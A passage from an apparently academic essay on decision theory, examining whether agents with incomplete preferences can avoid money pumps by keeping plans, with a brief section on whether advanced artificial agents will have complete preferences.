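The mother's case shows that outcomes can include more than who gets what, but it doesn't show that plans matter for their own sake. Suppose she had privately decided on Abigail, without tossing a coin, and then given the treat to Benjamin. Neither child would have lost a fair chance, and she seems to have no reason to care about having changed her mind. The collector's decision to take the album is private in the same way.

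### Limits on redescription

If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, the axioms of expected utility theory no longer rule anything out. Broome's Maurice, for example, thinks staying at home is cowardly only when he could have gone mountaineering. He can escape the charge of cyclic preferences by counting staying at home as two different outcomes, one cowardly and one not.

That seems fair, but *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes an investor, Herb, who uses the same device without that excuse. Herb wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are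 not cyclic. The same trick would work for any cycle. Even a collector who paid for the egg could use it, by saying that they value "the egg less $1, after some haggling" above a free egg.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used this problem against moderate Humeanism, the view that no preference is irrational by itself but some combinations of preferences are. He argued that a ban on combinations rules out nothing unless rationality also limits what people may care about. He proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if some difference between them, perhaps that one involves cowardice, makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

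Gustafsson points out that Broome's rule fails if rationality ever requires a preferential gap. If two outcomes were so different that no preference between them would be rational, the rule would treat them as the same outcome. Gustafsson therefore proposes that outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

Both rules depend on a prior judgement about what it is rational to care about, and Filipović doubts that we can make it in a principled way. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether that feeling entitles him to distinguish the outcomes. If it does, Herb's hatred of certain comparisons seems to count too. Filipović suggests giving up fine-grained redescription and accepting that requirements like transitivity apply only in some domains.

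James Dreier has proposed a more permissive test, which Mamou (2018) discusses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. On this test, Maurice is rational if he cares about how staying at home relates to the option he refused, and irrational if he merely failed to notice the cycle. To find out which, we can ask what he would prefer in choices he could never actually face. We could likewise ask the collector whether they would rather have the album as planned or against the plan, although nobody could offer them that choice.

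A collector who sincerely preferred the album as planned would seem to pass Dreier's test. Mamou thinks answers to such questions are evidence of rationality but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In Mamou's view, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem includes whatever is relevant to the agent, and provides no way to judge whether the description is legitimate.

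### Whether it is irrational to care

Gustafsson holds that caring about a plan for its own sake is irrational. By node 3, the candidate's reasons for planning to keep A no longer apply, and having made the plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. If we leave the plan out of the description, the candidate prefers C to A, and already did when making the plan.

The point about what the candidate prefers doesn't apply to the collector, who has never preferred the album less $1 to the egg. The remaining claim is that a past decision provides no reason. Even if so, it doesn't follow that the collector must be indifferent to whether they keep their plan. Nobody asks them for a reason to like Fabergé eggs. Under Gustafsson's rule, outcomes count as the same only if indifference between them is *required*, and the lack of a reason to care establishes that requirement only if preferences in general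 need reasons. Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what people may care about departs from a purely formal decision theory.

There may also be a reason to care about keeping one's plans. Piper imagines Phoebe, who resolves to drive a sick friend to hospital. Nothing about the situation changes, but she is later inclined to pay for a car service instead, because that would be less of a burden overall. For Piper, acting on the resolution helps to preserve a unified and coherent self, which is a good even when it doesn't maximise utility. If Maurice may care about being a coward, it seems Phoebe may care about being fickle. It is less clear that this concern could be strong enough to close large gaps, or that it should apply to every plan someone makes about an egg.

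The collector might instead prefer not to be exploited, a preference Gustafsson also finds in McClennen's 2009 paper. At node 2 they would compare "the egg less $1, having been exploited" with "the album, not having been exploited", and take the album. Gustafsson objects that by then the free egg is a sunk cost. It is irrational to pay for something you can have for free, but the collector can no longer have the egg for free, so paying for it is not irrational.

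That objection does not seem to apply to the candidate in the Upfront Money Pump, who faces the dean's bribe at node 1, before losing anything. Gustafsson answers that once the candidate has refused the bribe, they are no longer in danger of exploitation, and their preferences among the jobs will lead them to take B. The candidate can foresee this at node 1, so they should already regard the chance of keeping A for free as lost.

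This answer is convincing if the lost money is the only thing wrong with being exploited. Someone might also mind the dean getting away with it, which doesn't seem irrational. But a dislike of exploiters helps only when there is an exploiter, so it would not have helped Abraham, who could damage his son's trust for nothing without anyone profiting.

### Whether the original preferences survive

If it is permissible to care about one's plans, the collector can keep their gap between the egg and the album. They have no preference between the two before they make a plan, and they still have a gap between "the egg, as planned" and "the album, as planned", so their preferences remain incomplete. If they cared about plans all along, adopting one changes which outcomes their options lead to but leaves their preferences the same. In the revision version, the agent instead comes to prefer the album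 itself.

However, this defends only collectors who care about their plans. Someone who has the same gap but doesn't care about their plans still faces the original trees. If Gustafsson's forcing pump works against that person, it shows that having gaps without a strong attachment to one's plans is irrational. People who find it reasonable to have no preference between the egg and the album are unlikely to think that this depends on how much the collector cares about sticking to a plan. And a collector who starts to care about plans only to escape the pump has changed their preferences, and so, on Gustafsson's view, has conceded the argument.

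## Whether an agent can make itself keep a plan

On the constraint version of resolute choice, adopting a plan makes an agent unable to break it, even if the agent doesn't care about keeping plans. A collector who has planned to keep the egg, for example, cannot swap it for the album less $1 at node 4 of the Precaution Money Pump. Gustafsson traces this version to work by the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s and to a 1976 paper by Hammond.

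The usual example is Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens sing but knows that their song will make him want to go to them. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

### Ropes and savings clubs

Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) opens with a passage from that story. The paper is about people who plan their spending and then don't stick to the plan. They give less weight to pleasures that are further away. Suppose someone gives full weight to a pleasure now, a weight of 0.6 to one a year away, and 0.5 to one two years away. They can have 10 units of pleasure next year or 13 the year after. Today the later pleasure counts for more (6.5 against 6), so they plan to wait. A year later, it counts for only 7.8 against 10, so they take the 10. Strotz proves that people can be sure of confirming their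 earlier plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate.

Someone who foresees departing from a plan has two strategies. One is to "precommit", either by making it impossible to depart from the plan or by arranging a penalty for doing so. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, even though he could have used the interest from being paid sooner, and he thought that people join Christmas savings clubs for similar reasons. The other, called sophisticated choice, is to choose the best of the plans one will actually follow.

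Strotz thinks the real puzzle is why people don't bind themselves more often. He answers that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will come up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

In Strotz's examples, something other than the plan binds the agent, such as the rules of a savings club. Strotz even says it is irrational to follow an old plan just because it was once the best one. So his examples don't show that a plan can bind anyone by itself, although Gustafsson cites him for the constraint version.

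### What binding costs

Gustafsson doubts that an agent can make itself keep a plan. After making a plan, we still seem able to do something else. Even someone who will stick to their plan could depart from it, and the constraint version has to deny this.

He also objects that the constraint version changes the problem. The collector's tree includes an opportunity to swap at node 4. If the collector can remove that opportunity at node 1, removing it is a further option that the original tree doesn't contain. Similarly, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast and sailing past them untied are different options for Odysseus.

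A money pump requires an agent who knows the whole decision tree, and such an agent knows whether the tree contains a way to bind itself to a plan, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. An agent who considers only part of the tree might overlook that option. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) uses Odysseus as the motivating example for its theory of agents who cut their decision trees short.

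Suppose we add a locksmith at node 1 of the Precaution Money Pump who offers, for a fee, to lock the egg away until the offers are over. The collector can buy the lock, pay the exploiter $1 to go away, or refuse both and continue. If they accept Gustafsson's principle of precaution, they won't refuse both, because they might end up with the egg less $2. Whether they buy the lock or pay the exploiter then depends on the locksmith's fee.

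| Fee | What the cautious collector does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Locks the egg away | Egg |
| 50 cents | Locks the egg away | Egg less 50 cents |
| $1.50 | Pays the exploiter $1 | Egg less $1 |

The collector refuses the lock if it costs more than the exploiter's first offer. The job candidate can pay a $20 bribe at the first node, so the limit there is $20. When binding costs less than the limit, it reduces the loss, but the agent still pays for something it could have kept for free. When binding costs more, the agent faces the original pump again, as Gustafsson points out.

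Some agents may be made so that planning binds them to the plan at no cost. But the exploiter could then fine anyone who makes a binding plan. Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible situation in which the preferences force a loss, so it doesn't matter if binding usually costs little.

### When there is nothing to hold down

Odysseus needs ropes because he will want to go to the Sirens. The collector at node 4 has no comparable desire, because they do not prefer the album less $1 to the egg. They can keep the egg even though they are able to swap it, so Gustafsson's objections to the constraint version don't apply.

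When a person has no preference between two options, something still has to determine what they do. Gustafsson mentions Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's distinction between choosing an option and merely picking one, which is all we can do in such cases. A person may pick out of habit, by a rule for breaking ties, or because they remember planning to keep the egg and see no reason to reconsider. None of these adds an option to the decision tree or removes one.

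But not every tie-breaking rule works. Suppose the collector knows which rule they will follow, reasons backwards from node 4, and ignores precaution. The table shows what they would do at each node if they reached it.

| Rule when preferences don't settle the matter | Node 4 | Node 3 | Node 2 | Node 1 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favour the album | Swap | Swap | Refuse | Refuse | Album |
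| Favour the egg | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Egg |
| Accept whatever is on offer | Swap | Swap | Pay $2 | Pay $1 | Egg less $1 |

A collector who accepts whatever is on offer would pay $2 at node 2 rather than go on to get the album. Knowing this, they pay $1 at node 1 to avoid paying $2 later. Predicting their own choices perfectly therefore isn't enough to stop them losing a dollar. They also need a habit or rule that leads them to an outcome they could not have improved on. Following a maximal plan does this without requiring them to favour eggs or albums in general.

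### Being certain what one will do

Gustafsson thinks even a reliable habit doesn't help. His argument for precaution makes no assumptions about what the agent expects to do, so he thinks it should be just as convincing when a collector is certain how they will break a tie.

There may be a way to block this argument without giving up separability. Its first premise is that anyone who knows the tree and takes both steps towards the loss has violated a requirement of rationality. But someone can know the tree, meaning the options that will come up, without knowing which of them they will take.

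Suppose a collector has favoured family mementoes in every such choice for forty years. They do not prefer the egg to the album, and at node 1 they turn down the egg, justifiably certain that they will take the album. Then, on a whim, they take the egg less $1. Gustafsson holds that the whim is not irrational, so the collector's only mistake seems to be a false prediction that their evidence supported. He also allows that losing to an exploiter who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality.

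He could reply that this collector lost through their own free choice, not because someone else knew more. But if there was nothing wrong with that choice when they made it, the fact that it was theirs doesn't seem to make the earlier choice irrational. A defender of incomplete preferences can therefore accept separability and still reject precaution for agents with well-founded expectations about themselves.

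This defence depends on whether such expectations can be well founded. On Gustafsson's reading, Rabinowicz holds that one may reasonably expect to follow one's plan unless one prefers not to. But making a plan is not enough evidence that one will keep it. The collector also needs some reason to think that their plans usually guide what they do, such as a record of keeping earlier ones.

If the collector usually carries out their plans when they have no good reason not to, that record may be enough for them to expect to keep this plan, since they foresee no good reason to swap the egg. In the toxin puzzle, a person who plans to drink the toxin can foresee that they will have a good reason not to, which counts against predicting that they will drink it.

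A critic might point to another collector who has the same gaps but no idea what they will do at node 4. If precaution applies to this collector, they have to pay the dollar. We could blame their poor self-knowledge rather than their preferences, but Gustafsson could answer that they need self-knowledge because of the gaps. An agent with complete preferences that satisfy the other axioms could work out from those preferences how to avoid the loss, without any evidence about its habits. This is an advantage of complete preferences, but it doesn't show that gaps are irrational in someone who knows their own habits well.

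### A compromise among successive selves

An agent that will want to abandon its plan needs something stronger than habit to keep it. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jean-Yves Jaffray describes procedures for finding a plan that such an agent's successive selves could agree to keep. These selves act one after another, unlike subagents who trade at the same time.

One of his examples uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes betting at unknown odds. After a coin toss, it can bet on red or take a bet with a small bonus, on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Before the toss, a plan to take the bonus bet either way has a known one-in-three chance of winning, because the coin is equally likely to select black or yellow. After the toss, the odds of the bonus bet are unknown, and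 the agent would rather bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so before the toss it settles for another gamble that wins in exactly the same cases as the bonus plan but always pays slightly less.

Jaffray calls a strategy dominated if another available one is at least as good whatever happens and better in some case. The agent could avoid dominated strategies by letting its first self choose a plan that all the later selves must obey. But the first self would have to compare every possible plan, and the later selves may not be willing to obey the one it chooses. Under sophisticated choice, at the other extreme, the selves act like rivals in a game. Jaffray thinks they can do better than rivals, since they have some interests in common and can't hide their intentions from one another.

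At a minimum, the agent's successive selves can follow what Jaffray calls "justifiable choice". Each self rules out any move that is part of no undominated strategy, and otherwise chooses as it likes. This prevents money pumps in Jaffray's narrow sense, where an agent pays to return to a position it has already been in, and ensures that the agent never pays to avoid information. But when there are chance events, the agent may still end up with a dominated strategy by combining moves from several undominated ones.

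Justifiable choice would be enough to keep the collector from ending up with the album less $1. If we replace Jaffray's dominance with the collector's preferences, it rules out swapping at node 4, because the only plan that includes that swap leads to the album less $1, and the collector prefers the plan that leads to the album. In any tree without chance events, each path leads to a single outcome, so ruling out moves in this way leaves only outcomes that the agent could not have improved on.

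A fuller procedure guarantees an undominated strategy even with chance events:

1. Assign a positive weight to each possible event, as if it were a probability, and find the strategy with the highest weighted gain. Any such strategy is undominated, and dynamic programming can find it. Repeat this with several sets of weights.
2. Combine the resulting strategies into a smaller tree.
3. Work backwards through the smaller tree. At each node, compare only continuations that belong to one of these strategies, and let the self at that node select the one it likes best.

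The agent can carry out this procedure without comparing every possible plan, and the result reflects what its different selves want. But the procedure gives up separability, since a self may have to drop its favourite continuation because of what lies elsewhere in the tree. It is also limited to the strategies found in the first step, so it may miss one that all the selves would have preferred.

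It also assumes that each self will accept any sacrifice needed to avoid a dominated strategy. Jaffray finds this unrealistic and offers a version in which a self accepts a continuation only if it is at most a fixed amount worse than the best one that self knows it could enforce. This version can fail, because the list may contain no strategy that every self accepts.

Jaffray's agent and the collector differ most in how much their selves must sacrifice. When the collector follows a maximal plan in a tree without chance events, no later self has to accept anything it likes less than an available alternative, so the selves can cooperate even if they are unwilling to give anything up.

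### What is rational and what artificial agents will do

Gustafsson argues that rational agents must have complete preferences. Some writers on AI safety predict that advanced artificial agents will have them. They reason that such agents will not pursue a strategy when another is better by their own preferences, and that only agents who maximise expected utility can reliably avoid doing so. Since expected utility theory requires Completeness, these agents would have no preferential gaps.

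Thornley argued against this prediction in 2023. An agent that follows his rule against choosing an option after turning down a preferred one can avoid the money pumps for Completeness while its preferences stay incomplete. Developers who want an agent that doesn't waste money can therefore give it a disposition to follow this rule, or to keep its plans, instead of giving it complete preferences.

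Whether rationality requires a disposition to keep plans matters much less here. Even if Gustafsson is right that swapping the egg at node 4 isn't irrational, an agent built never to make that swap still keeps its dollar.

Precaution makes the difference between the two claims clearer. On Gustafsson's view, an agent certain to keep the egg at node 4 is still rationally required to pay $1 at node 1. A designer who cared only about results would build an agent that ignores this requirement. So even if Gustafsson's argument about rationality succeeds, it gives us little reason to expect competent artificial agents to have complete preferences.

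The philosopher Adam Bales, also writing in 2023, questions whether advanced agents will avoid exploitation. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows its preferences and is willing and able to exploit them. An exploiter could often use lies or threats instead, which also work on agents with complete preferences. Making preferences satisfy the axioms also takes effort and computing power that developers could use for other abilities. Bales points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, and that competition hasn't eliminated the practice. He concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation may bring artificial agents closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they are likely to meet, without making them do so fully.

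Bales accepts that there is a money pump for Completeness, so his doubts are independent of Thornley's. But they also apply to plan-keeping, since developers might not bother to protect an agent from exploiters it will never meet. Plan-keeping may still be the less demanding protection. The agent has to remember its plan, or what it has turned down, and look ahead when it chooses, but it doesn't need to rank every pair of options it might face.

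The disposition could still fail in practice. An agent that loses its record of earlier offers can't use them to decide what to refuse, and training might produce an agent that keeps its plans only in familiar situations. But the agent's preferences give it no motive to remove the disposition. Before the offers begin, it prefers keeping the egg for free to paying for it, and at node 4 it has no preference for the swap that the disposition prevents.

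None of this shows that advanced agents will have gaps in their preferences. Training might give them complete preferences for reasons unrelated to money pumps, or developers might find agents with complete preferences easier to build. Thornley's argument removes one reason to expect complete preferences, and their likelihood then depends on how people build and train the agents.

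## Plans under uncertainty

The collector always knows what each choice will lead to, but most agents don't, and uncertainty can itself create preferential gaps. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes an agent that cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and is offered two bets in quick succession on some hypothesis H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet 1 loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet 2 wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows that both offers are coming and that it will learn nothing about H in between.

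Accepting both bets yields $5 whatever happens, and refusing both yields nothing. Elga therefore holds that a rational agent will accept at least one. An agent who assigns H a precise probability x will do so. Bet 1 has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars, and Bet 2 has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars. Bet 1 is therefore worth taking if x is below 60%, and Bet 2 if x is above 40%. Any x meets at least one of these conditions.

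Elga argues against the view that some evidence doesn't support a precise probability. Suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste from a bag. It seems arbitrary to say that the chance that the next item is toothpaste is 54% rather than 18%. Many philosophers would represent a reasonable opinion here by a set of probabilities.

Suppose the agent's probabilities for H range from 10% to 80%. Like Bewley's investor, it prefers one option to another only if that option has higher expected utility under every probability in the range. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?* calls this the maximality rule. Bet 1 is worth $12.50 at one end of the range and −$5 at the other, so the agent has no preference between taking it and refusing it. Charging $1 for the bet would not change this, so the agent has a gap in its preferences rather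 than being indifferent.

| Plan | If H | If not H | Expected value, as H goes from 10% to 80% | Is there a plan the agent prefers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | $5 throughout | No |
| Accept only Bet 1 | −$10 | $15 | Falls from $12.50 to −$5 | No |
| Accept only Bet 2 | $15 | −$10 | Rises from −$7.50 to $10 | No |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 throughout | Yes, accepting both |

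An agent that has refused Bet 1 can no longer get the certain $5, and it has a gap between Bet 2 and nothing. It is in the same position as the collector choosing between the album and the egg less $1. The case is non-forcing, since nothing requires the agent to refuse either bet.

### Sally's second bet

Elga considers several rules that would forbid refusing both bets while leaving the agent free to refuse Bet 2 if it were offered alone. Under one rule, acting narrows the agent's range of probabilities. Refusing Bet 1 would raise the bottom of the range to 60%, and the agent would then accept Bet 2. This rule resembles the revision version of resolute choice, except that it changes the agent's beliefs instead of its preferences. Elga objects that someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although choosing a poncho is no evidence about the weather.

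Another proposal, which Elga calls Plan, does not change the agent's beliefs. When the agent refuses Bet 1, it plans to accept Bet 2 and then does so. A third proposal, Sequence, permits each refusal on its own but forbids refusing both bets.

Elga rejects Plan and Sequence for the same reason. Sally cares only about money and has a wide range of probabilities for rain. He compares a Sally who has refused Bet 1 and now faces Bet 2 with one who only ever faces Bet 2. Accepting Bet 2 has the same consequences in both cases, and so does refusing it. Elga concludes that she can't be rationally required to accept it in one case and rationally permitted to refuse it in the other.

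One might reply that only the Sally who refused Bet 1 would be breaking a plan. Elga asks whether she minds breaking plans. If she does, she cares about something besides money, but the example assumes she cares only about money. If she doesn't, it is mysterious why breaking a plan should count against her choice. Elga says a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors.

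This again applies separability, here to an agent that can't escape it by caring about its plans. The comparison with mirrors seems unfair, because keeping mirrors intact does nothing for Sally's finances, whereas a habit of sticking to maximal plans guarantees that she won't refuse both bets. But this shows only that the habit is useful. Elga can still ask why breaking it once would be irrational.

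In a note on resolute choice, Elga endorses an objection from Bratman, modelled on J. J. C. Smart's charge that rule utilitarians "worship" rules. It seems odd to value a rule for its benefits and then follow it when breaking it would bring greater benefits. That is a good objection to keeping a plan one would prefer to break, but it doesn't apply to the Conservative Approach, because Sally has no preference for refusing Bet 2.

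### Replies that do without plans

Some of Elga's critics appeal to foresight instead. Under the rule called maximin, an agent chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Each bet on its own has a negative lowest expected value, so a myopic maximin agent refuses both. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out that a maximin agent that looks ahead does better. It can foresee that it will accept Bet 2 if it has accepted Bet 1, because doing so secures $5, and that it will refuse Bet 2 otherwise. Its choice about Bet 1 is therefore between $5 and nothing.

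Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point but notes that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, raises a problem that matters more here. Maximin ranks every pair of options, so an agent who follows it avoids the loss by having complete preferences.

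Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people without precise probabilities can predict their own choices. Suppose a bookmaker offers you two bets on the weather in London years from now, and you accept both on a whim. If the betting slips blow away and the bookmaker offers you the same bets five minutes later, you might refuse both. Mahtani argues that this instability is typical of such people, so a reply to Elga shouldn't assume that they know what they will do next.

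The puzzle is then why such unstable behaviour should become orderly when someone faces Elga's two bets. Mahtani thinks that Plan and Sequence are at least the right kind of answer, though they still have to meet Elga's objections. Rationality might require a plan when an agent can see both bets coming, without requiring one for every bet that might blow away. Plans can also supply some of the missing predictability, because an agent with unpredictable whims may still know that it usually does what it has planned.

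*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) offers a rule that solves Elga's case, then presents another puzzle that is harder for imprecise agents to avoid. As Bradley explains the rule, an agent avoids any choice that could begin a sequence it recognises as inadmissible, that is, best under none of its probabilities. Refusing Bet 1 could begin such a sequence and accepting it could not, so the agent must accept. The rule is much like Gustafsson's precaution and has the same limitation. Bradley notes that it doesn't help in a problem of Hammond's where, as in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, every initial choice could begin a bad sequence. An agent can still avoid bad sequences in such problems by keeping to a maximal plan.

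Sarah Moss suggests that an agent "identifies with" one probability in its set and acts on it. The agent may later identify with another, but this happens rarely and is unlikely in the moment between two bets. No single probability makes refusing both bets the right choice. On Susanna Rinard's view, it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse Bet 1, and likewise for Bet 2. But it is determinate that the agent may not refuse both, because refusing both is wrong on every probability in the set.

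Bradley argues that Sud's, Moss's and Rinard's rules are all too strict in other cases. Suppose an urn, like Jaffray's, holds 30 red marbles and 60 blue and yellow ones in unknown proportion. You bet on red or blue for one draw, then on "not red" or "not blue" for another, after the marble is replaced. Many people choose red and then "not red", because they know the odds of those bets. But under a single probability function, red is a better bet than blue only if red is more likely, and "not red" is a better bet than "not blue" only if blue is more likely. This pattern is therefore hard to make sense of under any of the three rules, although philosophers often use it to motivate imprecise probabilities.

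Plan-keeping does only slightly better. With prizes of $1, the popular plan of betting on red and then "not red" has an expected value of exactly $1. No other plan has a higher expected value under every probability, so this plan is maximal. But if the prize for blue is a cent higher, betting on blue and then "not blue" is worth $1 plus a cent times the chance of blue. An agent that is sure the urn contains some blue marbles prefers this second plan and can no longer adopt the popular one. Someone who thinks a cent shouldn't matter here will see this as a drawback of judging whole plans by maximality.

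One can also deny that an agent must avoid the loss. Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a theory of rational choice may permit a sure loss but should never require one. Gustafsson makes the same distinction between forcing and non-forcing pumps. Elga admits having no further argument that refusing both bets is irrational, and invites readers to imagine someone doing it. If Bradley and Steele are right, Elga's case does not count against imprecise probabilities, though an agent that would rather have the $5 still has a use for a plan.

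### Thornley's rule and bad luck

No uncertainty is resolved between Elga's two bets. Thornley's rule against choosing an option after turning down a preferred one has problems when a chance event occurs between choices.

Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a gamble that gives it an even chance of winning $200 and, if it loses, a choice between $10 and $20. The agent loses. It prefers the $50 it turned down to both remaining amounts, so the rule, read literally, forbids it to take either. But the agent had bad luck and made no mistake, because the gamble was worth $110 on average to an agent that would take the $20 if it lost.

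The rule should therefore compare whole plans instead of single options. When chance events are possible, a plan must specify what to choose however they turn out, so it leads to a gamble over outcomes. The restated rule permits a choice only if it belongs to some maximal plan that fits all the agent's choices so far. The plan "gamble, and take $20 if you lose" is better than "gamble, and take $10 if you lose", so this rule forbids the $10 and permits the $20. Taking $50 at the start is no longer relevant, because the agent does not prefer that plan to gambling and taking the $20.

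The restated rule has a gap of its own, which a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare brings out.

### Hare's boxes

In 2010 Hare described a choice between two closed boxes. A fair coin determined which of two items went in each box, and someone added a dollar to one of the boxes. In the collector's version, the left box contains the egg if the coin landed heads and the album if it landed tails, and the right box contains the other item. The dollar is in the left box.

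The simple argument for taking the left box is that each box is equally likely to contain the egg or the album, and the left one also contains a dollar. But the collector knows that they would lose their preference for the left box if they looked inside. After heads, they would see the egg plus $1 on the left and the album on the right, and after tails, the album plus $1 on the left and the egg on the right. In both cases, they have a preferential gap between the contents of the two boxes.

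Suppose the collector makes a plan before the toss, then opens both boxes and takes one. They have four plans:

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Is there a plan the collector prefers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the left box | Egg plus $1 | Album plus $1 | No |
| Take the right box | Album | Egg | Yes, taking the left box |
| Take the egg | Egg plus $1 | Egg | No |
| Take the album | Album | Album plus $1 | No |

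A collector who planned to take the left box and follows the Conservative Approach will take it whichever way the coin lands, since they never prefer what is in the right box. They get the extra dollar without acting against any preference.

The restated version of Thornley's rule doesn't guarantee this. It permits taking the album after heads, because that choice belongs to the maximal plan of always taking the album. It also permits taking the egg after tails, which belongs to the maximal plan of always taking the egg. But a collector disposed to make both choices would always take the right box. Jaffray's "justifiable choice" had the same weakness.

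This collector misses out on money over many tosses, though it's not obvious that they lose anything in a single one. If they take the album after heads, they have missed only the egg plus $1, which they don't prefer to the album. But suppose they do this a hundred times, and the coin lands heads fifty times. They end up with fifty eggs and fifty albums, when always taking the left box would have given them the same collection plus $100. To rule out this disposition, the collector has to settle on a particular plan before the toss, whereas in trees without chance events they only had to remember what they had turned down.

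### Why the proof now needs Independence

In a tree without chance events, an agent that follows a maximal plan never comes to prefer departing from it. We need a further assumption to prove the same for trees with chance events.

Suppose the agent follows a maximal plan P and reaches a node n that it had a probability p of reaching. From n onwards, P leads to X, which may itself be a gamble. Suppose the agent now prefers some departure that leads to Y. Let Q be the plan that is the same as P except that it includes this departure. Seen from the outset, the two plans are:

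- P: X with probability p, and Z otherwise.
- Q: Y with probability p, and Z otherwise.

Z is what happens if the agent doesn't reach n, and it is the same under both plans. To show that P was not maximal, we have to infer from the agent's preference for Y over X that it preferred Q to P. Without chance events, this inference was immediate, because p was 1 and the plans led to X and Y. When p is less than 1, the inference needs Independence, because P mixes X with Z and Q mixes Y with the same Z.

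Someone who violates Independence may therefore want to abandon a maximal plan. Suppose an agent prefers $100 for certain to a 90% chance of $150, but prefers a 9% chance of $150 to a 10% chance of $100. It has a 10% chance of reaching a node where it must choose between the $100 and the gamble. At the outset, it prefers the plan to gamble. If it reaches the node, it prefers the $100, and the Conservative Approach lets it abandon the plan. This agent has the same problem as the job candidate, and needs a stronger kind of resoluteness.

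Agents that follow the maximality rule are safe. If such an agent updates each probability in its set in the standard way as it learns, a departure that has higher expected utility at point n under every probability in the set also improves the whole plan under every probability that gives n a chance of occurring. Maximin agents are not safe, and Bradley attributes their aversion to information to a violation of Independence.

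Defenders of incomplete preferences can't take Independence for granted, though. Gustafsson's money-pump argument for it assumes Completeness. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) also shows that, given some plausible background assumptions, Independence conflicts with Negative Dominance, a principle that many people with incomplete preferences will find attractive. According to this principle, an agent prefers gamble F to gamble G only if it prefers some possible outcome of F to some possible outcome of G.

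Lederman introduces Negative Dominance with a shopper who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The shopper has a preferential gap between keeping what they have and trading two oranges for four apples, and another between keeping what they have and trading two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these trades gains one apple and one orange on average, and the shopper would welcome that gain if it were certain. But the toss will leave them with the result of one trade or the other, and they prefer neither result to what they have now. Negative Dominance therefore implies that they don't prefer the toss.

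Preferring the left box in Hare's case doesn't violate Negative Dominance, because one of its possible outcomes, the egg plus $1, is preferable to one of the right box's, the egg. Independence even supports this preference, since we can turn the right box's prospects into the left box's by two improvements, replacing the egg with the egg plus $1 and then the album with the album plus $1. But Lederman would give up Independence to keep Negative Dominance, and a plan-keeper who agrees loses the general proof. They could recover it by keeping only the part of Independence that the proof uses, which turns a preference at a later node into a preference at the outset.

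### Offers nobody foresaw

Even a plan that covers every chance event in the tree may omit an offer the agent never thought of. Suppose the collector has swapped the egg for the album, as planned, and believes the trading is over. A dealer then offers them the egg in exchange for the album and $1.

If the collector makes a new plan after each unexpected offer, the dealer can exploit them. The collector's options are now the album and the egg less $1, and they have a preferential gap between the two, so the new plan may be to accept the offer. A dealer who reveals one offer at a time could repeat this for as long as the gaps persist despite the charges.

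It is safer to treat whatever the plan leads to as the status quo and accept an unforeseen offer only if one prefers it to that outcome. This applies Bewley's inertia to the result of a plan. It lets the collector choose freely between the egg and the album at the outset, and then protects the collector from the dealer.

This works where there are no chance events and the agent's preferences are transitive and stable. Suppose the agent's maximal plan leads to X, and it accepts surprise offers until it has Z, which it prefers to X. If it preferred some outcome Y in the original tree to Z, it would also prefer Y to X, and the plan would not have been maximal. It also cannot prefer any surprise offer it rejected to Z. It rejected the offer because it did not prefer it to what it had or expected at the time, and since then it has only moved to things it prefers.

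An agent that follows any such policy can still miss a better option that it had no reason to expect. Someone who sells the album for $500 may hear the next day from a buyer who would have paid $600. An agent with complete preferences has the same problem, so such a loss shows only that the agent lacked information.

Some surprises make the agent's planned outcome impossible. Suppose the album burns, and the insurer offers the collector either the egg less $1 or the egg less $2. Thornley's original rule would forbid both, because the collector once turned down the egg. A plan-keeper can no longer carry out the old plan, so they make a new one from the remaining options and take the egg less $1. Because of the fire, they end up a dollar worse off than if they had kept the egg.

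A critic might point out that complete preferences offer some protection without any special policy. An agent with complete and transitive preferences that never trades for something it likes less can't end up worse off than it started, however many surprises it meets. The collector can end up worse off if they trade freely between options they haven't ranked. But they can avoid this without closing any gaps in their preferences, by refusing unforeseen trades unless they prefer what they would get.

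Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse for having no plan when offers are repeated. A collector who has met the dealer ten times has good evidence that more offers are coming, even if they can't predict what the offers will be. The collector can therefore adopt a general plan, such as never paying to recover something they gave up for free.

### Forgetting the plan

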